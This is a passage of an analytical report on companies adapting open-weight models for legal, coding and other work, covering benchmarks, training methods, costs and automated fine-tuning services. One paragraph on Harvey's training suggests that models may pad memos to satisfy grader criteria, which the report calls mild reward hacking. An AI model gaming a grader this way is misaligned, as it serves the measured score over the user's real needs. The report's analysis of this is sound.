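Thomson Reuters tested its model on public benchmarks and on others that it had built itself, and ran every model through the same harness.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B (base) | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (average of ten tests) | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax (average of two) | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
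| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Average of all 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

Thomson matched Opus 4.8 in law and scored one point lower on the overall average. Its average gain over the base model was 5.5 points, but more than half of that came from two of the 24 tests, political neutrality and long documents. Without those two tests, the average gain was 2.9 points.

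The long-document gain is also suspicious, because the base model's score of 53.0 may reflect a formatting or configuration problem more than a lack of ability. Qwen3.6-35B, a much smaller related model, scored 73.8 on the same test, and the large model had already reached 74.6 after the political stage, which was not meant to improve its reading of long documents.

The team's results show drops of 2.5 points in factuality and 6.4 points in robustness as well as a drop in coding, although the team describes coding as the only area with mild forgetting. Robustness here includes whether the model follows the right person's instructions and notices when a question lacks information. The drops in factuality and robustness are far smaller than the worst in Thinking Machines' experiment, but a law firm would care about both.

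The company also asked experts to compare answers without knowing which system had written them, and collected more than 3,000 rated conversations. On legal questions, the experts preferred the Thomson system in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on which OpenAI or Anthropic model it was compared with, and the rival in 26% to 33%. On general questions, they preferred the Thomson system in 43% to 59% and the rival in 27% to 40%. The Thomson system had access to licensed legal databases and the Reuters news feed, while its rivals had the open web. Chen and colleagues present this as a comparison of whole systems, and it is good evidence that a lawyer would like the product. The comparison can't show how much the training contributed, since Claude might have done just as well with the same databases.

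Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles only 5% to 10% of inference (running models on users' requests) in CoCounsel. Most of that is high-volume document analysis, such as reviewing a company's contracts before a merger. CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for much of the rest.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Thomson's biggest legal gain, from 70.6 to 85.7, was on the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Harvey designed. LAB has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Harvey published most of them and held some back for testing. Each task gives the model a request like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer, averaging about 50 words, and a folder of documents from an invented client matter. The model has to find the relevant facts, often spread across several files, and produce a finished memo, marked-up contract or spreadsheet. Another model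 then grades the work pass or fail on each of about 50 criteria.

Harvey's headline measure is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. The rule is strict because a contract review can be 98% right and still miss a clause that makes the deal fail. Thomson's scores on LAB are almost certainly shares of individual criteria met, which run far higher. At the end of October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside test on 120 held-back tasks. It met 96.3% of individual criteria and met every criterion on 27.1% of tasks.

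Arithmetic accounts for most of this difference. Kimi K3 met 93.5% of criteria in the same test. If its misses were spread at random over tasks with 50 criteria each, it would meet every criterion in 0.935⁵⁰ of the tasks, or 3.5%. It completed 12.9%, so its misses must be concentrated in some tasks. Near the top of the scale, a small improvement on each criterion greatly increases the share of tasks completed. By the same formula, a model that raised its pass rate on each criterion from 95.7% to 96.8% would go from completing about 11% of tasks to about 20%.

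### Tenet

Harvey had tried adapting smaller or older models before Tenet. It had found post-training harder in law than in coding because legal data is private, and it worked with Baseten on a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model. In a separate test, Fireworks AI fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on records of completed work, and the model passed 15 of 100 LAB tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 0.863 to 0.886.

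Harvey built Tenet on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The investor Tunguz says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The choice was awkward for Harvey because OpenAI backs the company. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes Tenet as a model designed to replace OpenAI's in Harvey's product, and one that uses Chinese weights for privileged client work.

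Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes the training method. Harvey skipped continued pre-training and went straight to reinforcement learning, with about 1,750 tasks built in the same way as LAB's. The tasks used synthetic data, public legal material and work by human experts, but no customer data. For each update, the model made eight attempts at each of eight tasks. A run of 150 updates used about 10,000 attempts, some of which lasted more than 1,000 turns.

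The reward combined the fraction of criteria met with a count of the legal issues the model had resolved, plus a bonus for perfect work. An older Kimi model graded the attempts. When the attempts in a group scored nearly the same, the software graded them again so the model would not learn from noise in the grades. A small adjustment favoured shorter documents, and Harvey also rewarded the model for reaching the same result with fewer tokens.

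Harvey trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64 across the entire network, which is consistent with Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA is enough for this kind of training. The job still used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips over two months. If the chips ran throughout, that is more than 200,000 chip-hours, over twice Thomson's final run. Most of the work in this kind of training is generating and grading attempts, which LoRA does little to reduce.

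Fireworks AI supplied the training system and solved a problem that a newcomer might not recognise. One program generates the attempts and another updates the model, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The weight used in asynchronous training is a ratio of these probabilities, so small mismatches can build up until the run collapses. Kimi K3 makes this worse because it sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny difference can change which ones. Fireworks AI builds the two programs together so that their probabilities match, and the training run reuses each attempt's choice of sub-networks.

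The results compare Tenet with the untrained Kimi K3:

| Test | Designed by | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, all-pass rate | Harvey | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, all-pass rate | Harvey | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | Mercor | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | Crosby | 49.3% | 55.5% |

Tenet scored 19.7% on LAB's 120 tasks (about 24 tasks), compared with 10.8% (13 tasks) for the base model, at almost the same running cost per task. It came second among the models compared. Its training tasks shared LAB's structure, but the test tasks were new. If the two runs were independent samples, the nine-point gap would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the improvement is probably real but could easily be half or one and a half times as large.

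The two scores also come from different runs. Harvey did its own run of Tenet, with an added tool for declaring a task finished, but took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI. When Vals AI later added that tool, removed 17 criteria that no model could satisfy and fixed other faults, Kimi K3 rose from 10.8% to 12.9% without further training. LAB Contracts has 50 test tasks, so a gain of two points amounts to one task.

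APEX Agents and Redline Bench are better tests of whether the training carried over to other work, because neither appeared in training and other companies designed them, though one of those companies, Mercor, also supplied Harvey with expert data. On APEX Agents, Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness but compared it with Kimi K3's score from Mercor's harness. Kimi K3 without the additional training scores 67.5% in Harvey's harness, so 8.7 points of the 15.2-point gain come from the harness and 6.5 from training. On Redline Bench, which was run in Crosby's standard harness, the gain was 6.2 points. Training therefore added about six points on two tests with different designers and tools, which is a more believable estimate of transfer than the 15 points in the headline comparison.

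Tenet's scores on tests of legal knowledge stayed about the same. On the hardest questions in a professional reasoning benchmark from Scale AI, it met 36.8% of criteria, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K3, a difference that was not significant. Tenet improved at working through files and finishing documents, which Harvey had trained it to do.

Harvey has also trained separate models for particular jobs. For one of these, merger due diligence, training contributed more than the harness. A model doing this job may have to search up to 80 million tokens of documents for risks, and no standard system that Harvey tested met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey and Baseten built a harness in which a lead agent searches the collection with code and hands parts of the job to helpers. GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the criteria in this harness, and 60.1% after it was fine-tuned on its own most thorough attempts.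 It improved mainly because it learned to hand more of the reading to helpers.

### Four American base models

In November 2026 Harvey applied the recipe to four US open-weight models, including Thinking Machines' Inkling, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI's Beam. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and Beam has 501 billion, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). Both had come out in mid-October, so a team with its tasks and graders ready could adapt a new base model within weeks.

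These models started at very different levels. In Vals AI's October test, Muse Spark Open completed 25.0% of LAB tasks, Beam 4.6% and Inkling 3.8%. Even before Harvey gave it any special legal training, Muse Spark Open scored higher than the 19.7% that Tenet had reached on the earlier version of the test. The choice of base model can evidently matter more than months of adaptation.

After Harvey's training, Muse Spark Open reached 30.3%. But when a model-based grader compared work from before and after training, two of the four models showed no significant gain in preference. These results are compatible because the two measures reward different things.

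Suppose the untrained model writes a memo that meets 48 of 50 criteria, missing a filing deadline and one citation, and the trained model writes one that meets all 50. The all-pass rate changes from failure to success, but a grader comparing the two memos may well find both competent and prefer the one with the clearer opening. The opposite can happen with a weak base model. If training takes it from 20 criteria to 35, anyone would prefer the new memo, but both versions fail the all-pass test.

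The reward may widen the difference. Reinforcement learning pushes a model to meet the listed criteria, and on Tenet the gains came largely from more detailed answers and better citations. Nobody can list everything that makes a memo useful, such as knowing what to leave out. A model that adds a paragraph for every point a grader might check will complete more tasks without necessarily producing a better memo. At worst, this is mild reward hacking, although a partner who needs every deadline in the document would still want the extra detail.

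Chance is a simpler explanation for part of the result. A comparison that finds no significant gain can miss a small one, and the rise from 25.0% to 30.3% is only about six tasks out of 120, from two scores that may not share identical test conditions. A high score for one model is also little evidence about the other three. The results support the claim that this training makes models more thorough at LAB-style assignments, but they are much weaker evidence that lawyers would generally prefer the work.

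### Composer 2 and C3 AI's Narwhal

Coding companies can set rewards more easily, because software can run a program and check whether it works. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, followed much the same sequence as Thomson Reuters to build its Composer 2 model. According to Lorica, Cursor tested candidate base models on coding knowledge and on its own code, and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It then continued the model's pre-training, and afterwards used reinforcement learning in coding environments with tools similar to those in its editor.

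A model that has learned to write good code in isolation may still search the wrong files, edit the right one in the wrong format or stop before running the tests. Training it in a copy of the product, with the tools its users will give it, can correct these mistakes because they lower its reward. Harvey saw the same benefit when it trained a model to extract information from up to 10,000 documents at a time. Harvey reports that training in the product's own harness taught the model to leave a cell unanswered when the question did not apply and to cite the relevant passage without padding. The model scored 12.1 points higher than the strongest alternative on citations and 3.6 points higher on answers.

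Cursor built its own systems for distributed training and for running many isolated coding sessions, so it relied on outsiders less than Harvey did. It still offers other companies' models alongside Composer.

C3 AI sells business software that uses the Type System, a proprietary programming framework. The framework does not appear in public training data, so general models were unlikely to work with it well without help. On the company's internal coding test, a model with only retrieval passed 11% of the time. Adding agents and tools raised frontier models' pass rate to about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

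These figures explain why C3 AI wanted a model that had learned the framework, but they all come from methods that leave the model unchanged, so they don't measure how much better its own model, Narwhal, performs. Narwhal now handles coding, documentation and customer support for C3 AI's products. The company credits a small data-science group with the work and has repeated the process over five generations as stronger open models appeared. Keeping the data and tests while planning to replace the base model is one way to handle the problem that ended Harvey's first custom model.

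### Smaller and narrower models

Cisco, Reddit and Travelers have built models for more limited jobs, and there is less evidence of how well these models work. Cisco further pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text, and is adding the resulting model to products that detect and investigate attacks. With 8 billion parameters, it is about a fiftieth the size of Thomson and far easier to run on a company's own machines.

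Reddit wanted a model that could account for how its communities behave and what their moderators need to know. It used Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies partly trained models and runs the training infrastructure. Reddit reports that it now misses fewer threats and has replaced several moderation models with one. Some of that benefit could come from consolidating the models or from using a newer one.

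The insurer Travelers has a model similar to the imaginary insurer's at the start of this report. Forrester lists TravelersLLM among the year's new custom models and says it is meant to support analysis and research for underwriting, which is deciding which risks to insure and at what price. Forrester gives no test results, so TravelersLLM is evidence of an insurer's interest in the method but not yet of its success.

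### Staff, data and outside help

All these companies started from someone else's model, and most gave it a job they already understood well. Thomson Reuters, Harvey, Cursor and C3 AI also had their own tests before they had a good model. Having those tests may be the hardest part to copy. The 30-person model team at Thomson Reuters could do so much partly because the company employs more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. Its engineers could ask them what a good answer looked like, check whether an automatic grader agreed with them, and collect new questions where the training data was thin.

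The companies differed more in their need for private text. Thomson Reuters had several trillion tokens of its own content, including decades of editors' notes on how cases and statutes relate to one another. Harvey used no customer data and built its training tasks from synthetic matters, public law and paid experts. Both improved on their base models, so a private archive isn't essential for better performance on legal tasks. But Thomson Reuters's continued pre-training was meant to add knowledge, while Harvey's training of Tenet changed how the model approaches an assignment and left its legal knowledge largely unchanged. A company whose information is absent from public sources, as C3 AI's is, therefore can't rely on Harvey's approach alone.

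Money and general skill can replace some of this expertise, and other companies now sell that skill. Besides Fireworks AI and Baseten, Harvey worked with Applied Compute on document extraction, with Engram on a model that memorises a firm's files, and with Mercor and others on expert data. Thomson Reuters had far more in-house expertise but still brought in DatologyAI to select its training text and Imperial College to help change the model's political answers. Harvey's suppliers could provide chips, training software and people to write tasks, but Harvey still had to decide what a finished piece of legal work should contain.

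## When does owning a specialised model pay?

A company that trains its own model pays most of the cost up front and gets it back through savings on each task afterwards. The number of tasks it needs is:

break-even tasks = fixed cost / saving per task

In June 2026 Fireworks AI and Harvey ran several models on the same 100 tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). Claude Opus 4.7 cost $954 and a fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 cost $84, a saving of $8.70 a task. At that rate, a firm that spent $450,000 on training, about the cost of Thomson Reuters' final run, would break even after about 52,000 tasks. A firm that spent $40 million, as Thomson Reuters did on its whole effort, would need about 4.6 million tasks. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine one company's training bill with a saving from two other companies' test, and Fireworks AI estimated the running costs from list prices.

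A firm with 200 such tasks a day would recover $450,000 in about nine months and $40 million in 63 years. Harvey processes 13 trillion tokens a month, according to *Defection! OpenAI's Own Son Chose Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan. Even at a million tokens per task, that is 13 million tasks a month, enough to recover $40 million in 11 days. Harvey's everyday requests must be much cheaper than LAB's long assignments, so the real saving would be smaller, but Harvey has far more volume than it needs to recover the money.

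Training a specialised model is harder to justify when the task is already cheap. Suppose the imaginary insurer pays 5 cents to process a claim with a rented model and would pay 1 cent with its own. Even a small $100,000 project would then need 2.5 million claims to recover its cost.

### Hosting and retraining

The simple rule treats training as a single purchase, but a specialised model loses value when a better base model appears. Harvey worked with Kimi K2.6 in June, released a model built on Kimi K3 in August and was training four American base models by November. A firm that hosts its own model also pays for the machines whether or not anyone is using them. A yearly version of the rule includes both costs:

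break-even tasks per year = (training cost / useful life in years + yearly hosting cost) / saving per task

Suppose the $450,000 model lasts six months and runs on eight chips rented at $5 an hour each. Training then costs $900,000 a year and hosting about $350,000. The firm no longer pays per token, so it saves the full $9.54 it would have paid for Opus to do each task. To break even, it needs to run about 131,000 tasks a year, not counting staff costs.

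Setting up a model also takes work. According to Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, a company must first decide which model to use, how to host it and which jobs to give it (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). It also has to test the model and check the download for malware.

### Switching models or training them

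A bigger problem is that almost none of the $8.70 saving came from training. The unmodified Kimi K2.6 was slightly cheaper to run than the fine-tuned version. The last column of the table below adds the cost of correcting each model's work, assuming 50 criteria per task and $5 of a lawyer's time for each criterion missed.

| Model | Cost of 100 tasks | Tasks meeting every criterion | Criteria met | Cost per task with corrections |
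|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $954 | 14 | 91.1% | $31.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | $560 | 11 | 89.2% | $32.60 |
| GLM 5.1, unmodified | $121 | 12 | 89.2% | $28.20 |
| Kimi K2.6, unmodified | $75 | 11 | 86.3% | $35.00 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | $84 | 15 | 87.6% | $31.80 |

Fine-tuning improved Kimi's work at almost no extra running cost, but the gain in completed tasks, from 11 to 15, is small enough to be due to chance. On these assumptions, the firm would have done better to download GLM 5.1 and use it without fine-tuning.

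I assumed that each correction costs $5, which is one minute of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. At that price, the fine-tuned Kimi's extra mistakes cancel its entire saving over Opus, and if corrections cost more, Opus is cheaper. A software vendor may see this differently from its customers, because the vendor pays for the tokens while the customers' lawyers make the corrections.

Training saves more when it lets a small model do a large model's job, or lets a model finish in fewer steps. Harvey and its partner Engram trained a 27-billion-parameter model to memorise a firm's past work so it wouldn't have to reread the same files for every question. It earned 190.8 points per 100,000 tokens on Harvey's test, compared with 37.2 for models of that size without this training and 129.3 for the best frontier set-up. Harvey says the cost per query fell by 90%. The test used synthetic legal matters,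 and Harvey would presumably have to repeat the training for each law firm. For bulk document review, Harvey's specialised model costs about a tenth as much per answer as the strongest alternatives, though some of that saving must come from its cheaper base model.

Bridgewater, an investment firm, had a similar result with Thinking Machines. *Do Smaller AI Models Threaten the Big Technology Companies?* (Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, 2026), a *Financial Times* column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, reports that Bridgewater's experts first wrote detailed prompts, but accuracy stalled below 80%. Fine-tuning an open-weight Qwen model on how the firm's investors worked raised accuracy to 85%. The fine-tuned model made about 30% fewer errors than frontier models, at a fourteenth of the cost. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think this lead may last longer than most because it depends on judgements that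 outsiders can't see. They contrast it with the Kimi experiment. Anthropic had released a better Opus days before Fireworks AI and Harvey published their results, so the fine-tuned Kimi model had already lost its lead in quality, though it was still far cheaper.

### Harvey's margins

Harvey had a pressing reason to cut its costs. Its direct costs of serving customers rose from about 50 cents per dollar of revenue at the start of 2026 to $1.50 by June, taking its gross margin from about 50% to minus 50%, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). Customers had begun using its AI agents far more after an update in March, and OpenAI and Anthropic charge business customers for usage on top of their subscription fees.

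Harvey's margin turned positive again after it released Tenet and made other changes to how it uses AI, according to unnamed people familiar with the company. Harvey declined to comment. Tenet probably accounts for only part of the recovery. It had been out for about a month when Bloomberg reported the recovery, and Harvey had announced it as a research preview that was not yet in production. Sending more requests to cheaper models could have produced much of the improvement.

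Other start-ups are also building their own models or considering it. Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, now sends 80% of customer queries to its own models. Abridge is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights. The expense-management company Ramp is considering training a model for the first time, an idea that its co-chief executive Karim Atiyeh said "made absolutely no sense a year ago".

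Decagon says it trained its own models because it needed speed, and that cost was a secondary reason. Nobody will use a customer-service agent that takes eight seconds to reply. Small models are fast enough but need heavy fine-tuning to be good enough, and Decagon found that frontier labs didn't offer small models it could change as much as it needed. It therefore trained separate models for jobs such as recognising when a caller has finished speaking and detecting made-up answers.

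### Suppliers that cut off their customers

Some companies also worry that a supplier will raise its prices, compete with them or stop selling to them. Xinzhiyuan reports that OpenAI hired the founder of Ironclad, a contract-management company, to run its own legal business, and that Anthropic released a document-review tool for lawyers. Harvey's co-founder Gabriel Pereyra has called such suppliers future competitors.

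In June 2025, days after news broke that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

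Cursor got more warning. On 28 August 2026, after Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end their contract and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that Musk's companies had broken OpenAI's terms before and that Cursor would receive no future models.

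Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI's models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), it had its own Composer models and already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The law may offer less protection. The Next Web notes that the EU's switching rules help cloud customers who want to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier cuts them off. It is also unsettled whether the rules cover access to AI models at all.

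In both cases, one of the supplier's rivals had bought the customer or reportedly planned to, so the cut-offs are weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary hospital or insurer. Government action could affect more customers. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that some developers built products on Anthropic's Fable 5 before it was withdrawn shortly after release. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor describe brief US export restrictions on that model and point out that relying on Chinese base models also carries political risks.

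Fear of losing a supplier is a good reason to keep a tested open-weight model available. It is a much weaker reason to train one, because nobody can remotely withdraw a downloaded model, even an unmodified one.

### The case against training

If frontier models become cheaper after a company has paid for its own model, its break-even calculation may no longer hold. If Opus had cost half as much in the June test, the saving would have dropped from $8.70 to $3.93 a task, and the $450,000 model would have needed about 115,000 tasks to break even instead of 52,000. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Anthropic's models have become much more expensive while OpenAI's and open-weight models have become cheaper. A company with a large Claude bill may therefore be able to cut it just by switching to another closed model.

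Companies that never train a model can also benefit from open-weight models. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that these models limit what the frontier labs can charge, even with a small share of the market. A customer only needs a credible alternative to ask for a better price.

Several large companies have saved money without training a model. Uber cut its cost per AI session by 52% by moving some work to open-weight models, choosing models more carefully and reusing stored prompts, among other changes. AT&T used software that routes requests to different models, and the cost of some advanced tasks fell by up to 56%, with a 2% drop in quality. Gergely describes this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, but the quoted passage supports that figure only for some advanced tasks.

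Pinterest post-trained open models on its own data. Its chief executive told investors that this made them better for the company's purposes, and that open models cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. The company hasn't separated the effect of post-training from that of switching to open models, and the June test suggests that the switch alone could account for nearly all of the saving.

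Frontier models also do much of the hardest work. AT&T's developers use them to write complex code, and Thomson Reuters uses its own model for only a small share of CoCounsel's work. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Harvey's use of a mix of models is consistent with the claim.

Harvey is also the best-documented company to have tried customisation and given up, at least for a while. When general models overtook its first system in 2025, it planned to fine-tune several suppliers' models instead of building its own, according to Digital Watch. There are probably other, unreported cases, because companies have little reason to announce that they have abandoned a model.

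### Matching the model to the work

Renting a frontier model suits hard, varied or occasional work, and products that may not last. The software company SmartBear told Kulp that it had spent a year and a half finding out what AI could do for it, with little concern for cost. It is testing open-weight models now that it has something worth making cheaper. A company that trains its own model before it has found such a use may build one for a task that nobody needs.

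Running an unmodified open-weight model makes more sense for large volumes of ordinary work, such as summarising documents or routing requests. It also suits organisations that can't send their data to an outside supplier. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, told Kulp that this is why regulated businesses, such as banks and healthcare providers, are among the most interested in open models.

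Training is worth its cost when a narrow job comes up very often and the best unmodified model, even with good prompts and retrieval, falls short in a way that examples or rewards can correct. Decagon's need for fast replies and Bridgewater's unwritten methods both fit. A company should measure the gain against the best model it could download, because comparing with its current Opus bill will make almost any training project look good.

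It can also combine these options. In the June test, Fireworks AI had the unmodified GLM 5.1 do most of the work and call Opus for advice when it was uncertain, slightly less than once per task. The pair completed 18 of the 100 tasks, more than either model alone, and cost $368, well under half the cost of Opus alone.

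## Which parts of the work have been automated?

A company that has decided to train a model can buy software to do much of the work. Services run the chips, choose the settings, generate extra training examples and compare the results, and some are advertised as doing all of this from a one-line request. Automation of this kind is older than language models, and the earlier tools had a limitation that still applies.

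### Automated machine learning

In 2015, an insurer that wanted software to flag fraudulent claims had to pick a type of model, a way of preparing its data and a value for every setting. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, turns these choices into a search. Feurer, Klein and colleagues, in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, introduced a tool called Auto-sklearn, which looks for:

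best choice = the model type A and settings λ that minimise (1/K) × Σ error(A, λ, part k)

The software divides the training data into K parts. It trains a model on all but one part and measures the error on the part left out. It repeats this for every part and averages the errors. Auto-sklearn could choose from 15 types of model and 18 ways of preparing data, with 110 settings in all, so it could not try every combination. It used Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates how the settings affect the error, tests the most promising combination, and updates the estimate with the result. To save time, it began with settings that had worked on the 25 most similar of 140 earlier datasets.

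Searches of this kind worked well and soon took much less computing time. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) describes a version that did substantially better in ten minutes than the original did in an hour. The paper acknowledges that the additions also gave users more ways to set the tool up wrongly, so the developers automated some of those choices too.

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, had one network propose designs for another and trained 12,800 of those designs. The best one misclassified 3.65% of images in a standard test. The search reportedly used 800 chips for three to four weeks. The search in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) took less than four hours on one newer chip and found a design with an error rate of 2.82%.

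People still decided which designs the software could search. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) compared its learned search with random sampling from the same set of designs. The learned search did better by only a little over one percentage point, which suggests that much of the expertise had gone into choosing that set.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AutoML in 2017 as one answer to the shortage of machine-learning skills, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*. In January 2018, Google launched *Cloud AutoML* for businesses with little expertise. A customer could drag images into a web page and get a trial model in minutes, or one ready for production in a day. The Zoological Society of London hoped to use it to label millions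 of wildlife photographs. Like today's services, Cloud AutoML started from models somebody else had already trained.

Most people who used AutoML already knew a good deal about machine learning. For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 users, only two of whom had no formal training in machine learning. In *Fits and Starts* (2021), a study of 29 analysts and managers, the researchers classed just one as a "citizen data scientist". Neither study found many novices doing an expert's job, though both samples were small and Xin and colleagues found more than half of theirs through personal connections.

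AutoML tools mainly made experts faster. One of the people Xin and colleagues interviewed had examined 50 models in the time a team working by hand took to review two or three. Users rated AutoML 4.1 out of 5 for saving time and 3.88 for producing better models. One of the two novices said the tool had lengthened the project by suggesting so many unfamiliar models to look into. Another user's tool reported 94% accuracy, but the model was far less accurate when the team ran it elsewhere.

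Experts were still needed because the formula above takes the data and the measure of error as given, and those parts took the most human work. The users Xin and colleagues studied spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of those tasks by hand. AutoML does not correct mistakes in the data, so it tunes the model to reproduce them.

### Services that run the machines

Language models need far more computing power than the models that AutoML was built for, and many companies have nobody who can run a training job across dozens of chips. Tinker, which Thinking Machines made generally available in December 2025, runs these jobs for its users and does little else. The user writes a training loop, a short program that sets which examples to use, how to score the model's attempts and when to stop. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*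 (2025) explains that the program calls a few basic operations. "forward_backward" runs a batch through the model and calculates how to change the parameters, and "sample" generates text. Tinker schedules the work, allocates chips and saves copies of the model. The user can switch base models by changing one line of code.

According to VentureBeat, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that Tinker leaves users about 90% of their control over the algorithm while removing about 90% of the trouble with infrastructure. These figures are impressions, not measurements, but they describe the division of labour well. Users can still choose a bad dataset or a learning rate that is ten times too low.

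Together AI's *Together Post-Training* divides the work the same way, and the company also sells a managed service for customers who would rather submit a fine-tuning job and wait. Fireworks AI offers customers several levels of control. Its chief executive, Lin Qiao, said in *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models* that coding companies such as Cursor want to adjust everything themselves, while ordinary product engineers use a simpler toolkit. Fireworks AI also sends researchers to train customers' teams, so some of what it sells is still human expertise.

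Amazon's Nova Forge is more unusual because it gives customers access to unfinished versions of a model. According to *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, customers can start from a checkpoint, or saved copy, of Amazon's Nova model taken before, during or after the later stages of its training. AWS argues that fine-tuning a finished model comes too late to teach it a field thoroughly, which fits the results of *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. AWS recommends the earliest checkpoint for customers with large amounts of unlabelled text and a middle one for those with less.

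Customers can limit catastrophic forgetting with less trial and error by mixing Amazon's training data with their own. They can also connect their own reward functions, such as chemistry software that scores a proposed molecule. AWS's launch post includes no test results, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier checkpoints help. Its slogan, "build your own frontier models", is misleading because Amazon has already done the expensive part. Customers get a deeper kind of adaptation, then run the result on Amazon's cloud.

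### From a request to a model

Oumi, a Seattle start-up founded by former Google and Microsoft engineers, offers a platform that builds a custom model from a plain-language description of a task. The platform chooses how to measure success, generates training data, fine-tunes an open model, tests it for weaknesses and writes more data to correct them. In SiliconANGLE's *Oumi aims to simplify and automate custom AI model development* (2026), chief executive Manos Koukoumidis says that it "automates all the steps of an engineer". The company claims that it can build models up to 100 times faster than usual. Access costs $25 a month plus usage charges.

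Oumi's best example is Divisions Maintenance Group, which looks after commercial buildings and wanted a model to check invoices. GeekWire reports that accuracy rose from 72% to 99% with a model of fewer than a billion parameters, matching GPT-5.2. Oumi chose this case to publicise its product, but the result is plausible because checking invoices is a narrow job and a company can usually find out whether an invoice was valid.

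The approach is riskier when the right answer is a matter of judgement. Suppose the insurer asks for a model that recommends how to settle claims, and the platform generates both the training examples and the test. If the model that generates them was never trained on a certain policy exclusion, the exclusion will be missing from both. The new model could score 99% on the test and still recommend paying every claim that the exclusion covers.

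### How AutoAdapt works

Microsoft has published a much fuller account of a similar system. *AutoAdapt* (Sinha, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans and runs a model's adaptation from a task description, a dataset and a list of constraints. In the main experiments, the user asks for a model with at most 10 billion parameters that answers questions in a given field with over 90% accuracy and produces at least 200 words a minute.

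AutoAdapt starts from a map of possible decisions, which the researchers drew by hand and call the Adaptation Configuration Graph. The first decision is whether to use retrieval, supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Fine-tuning requires a choice between LoRA and similar methods, and a plan that uses LoRA must also set its rank and other settings. A plan can combine several routes, such as fine-tuning followed by DPO. The map rules out combinations that make no sense, such as setting a LoRA rank for a plan that doesn't use LoRA.

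At each decision, several AI agents debate what to do. They all use the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, with different instructions. Some propose options, drawing on web searches and a database that the team built from about 100,000 public descriptions of models and datasets. One critic compares the proposals with the user's constraints and another compares them with the data. A final agent combines their views, and the proposers revise their plans if a critic objects.

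The team published the agents' debate over medical exam questions. The agents chose fine-tuning over retrieval because most of the examples they had found used fine-tuning and because retrieval would need extra infrastructure. They didn't train or test a retrieval version. Sinha and colleagues explain that trying every option would take too many resources, so the software imitates an expert who chooses a method from experience. The references it listed for this medical decision included at least three collections of mathematics problems, although two human reviewers rated most of the retrieved sources as relevant when the team checked more widely.

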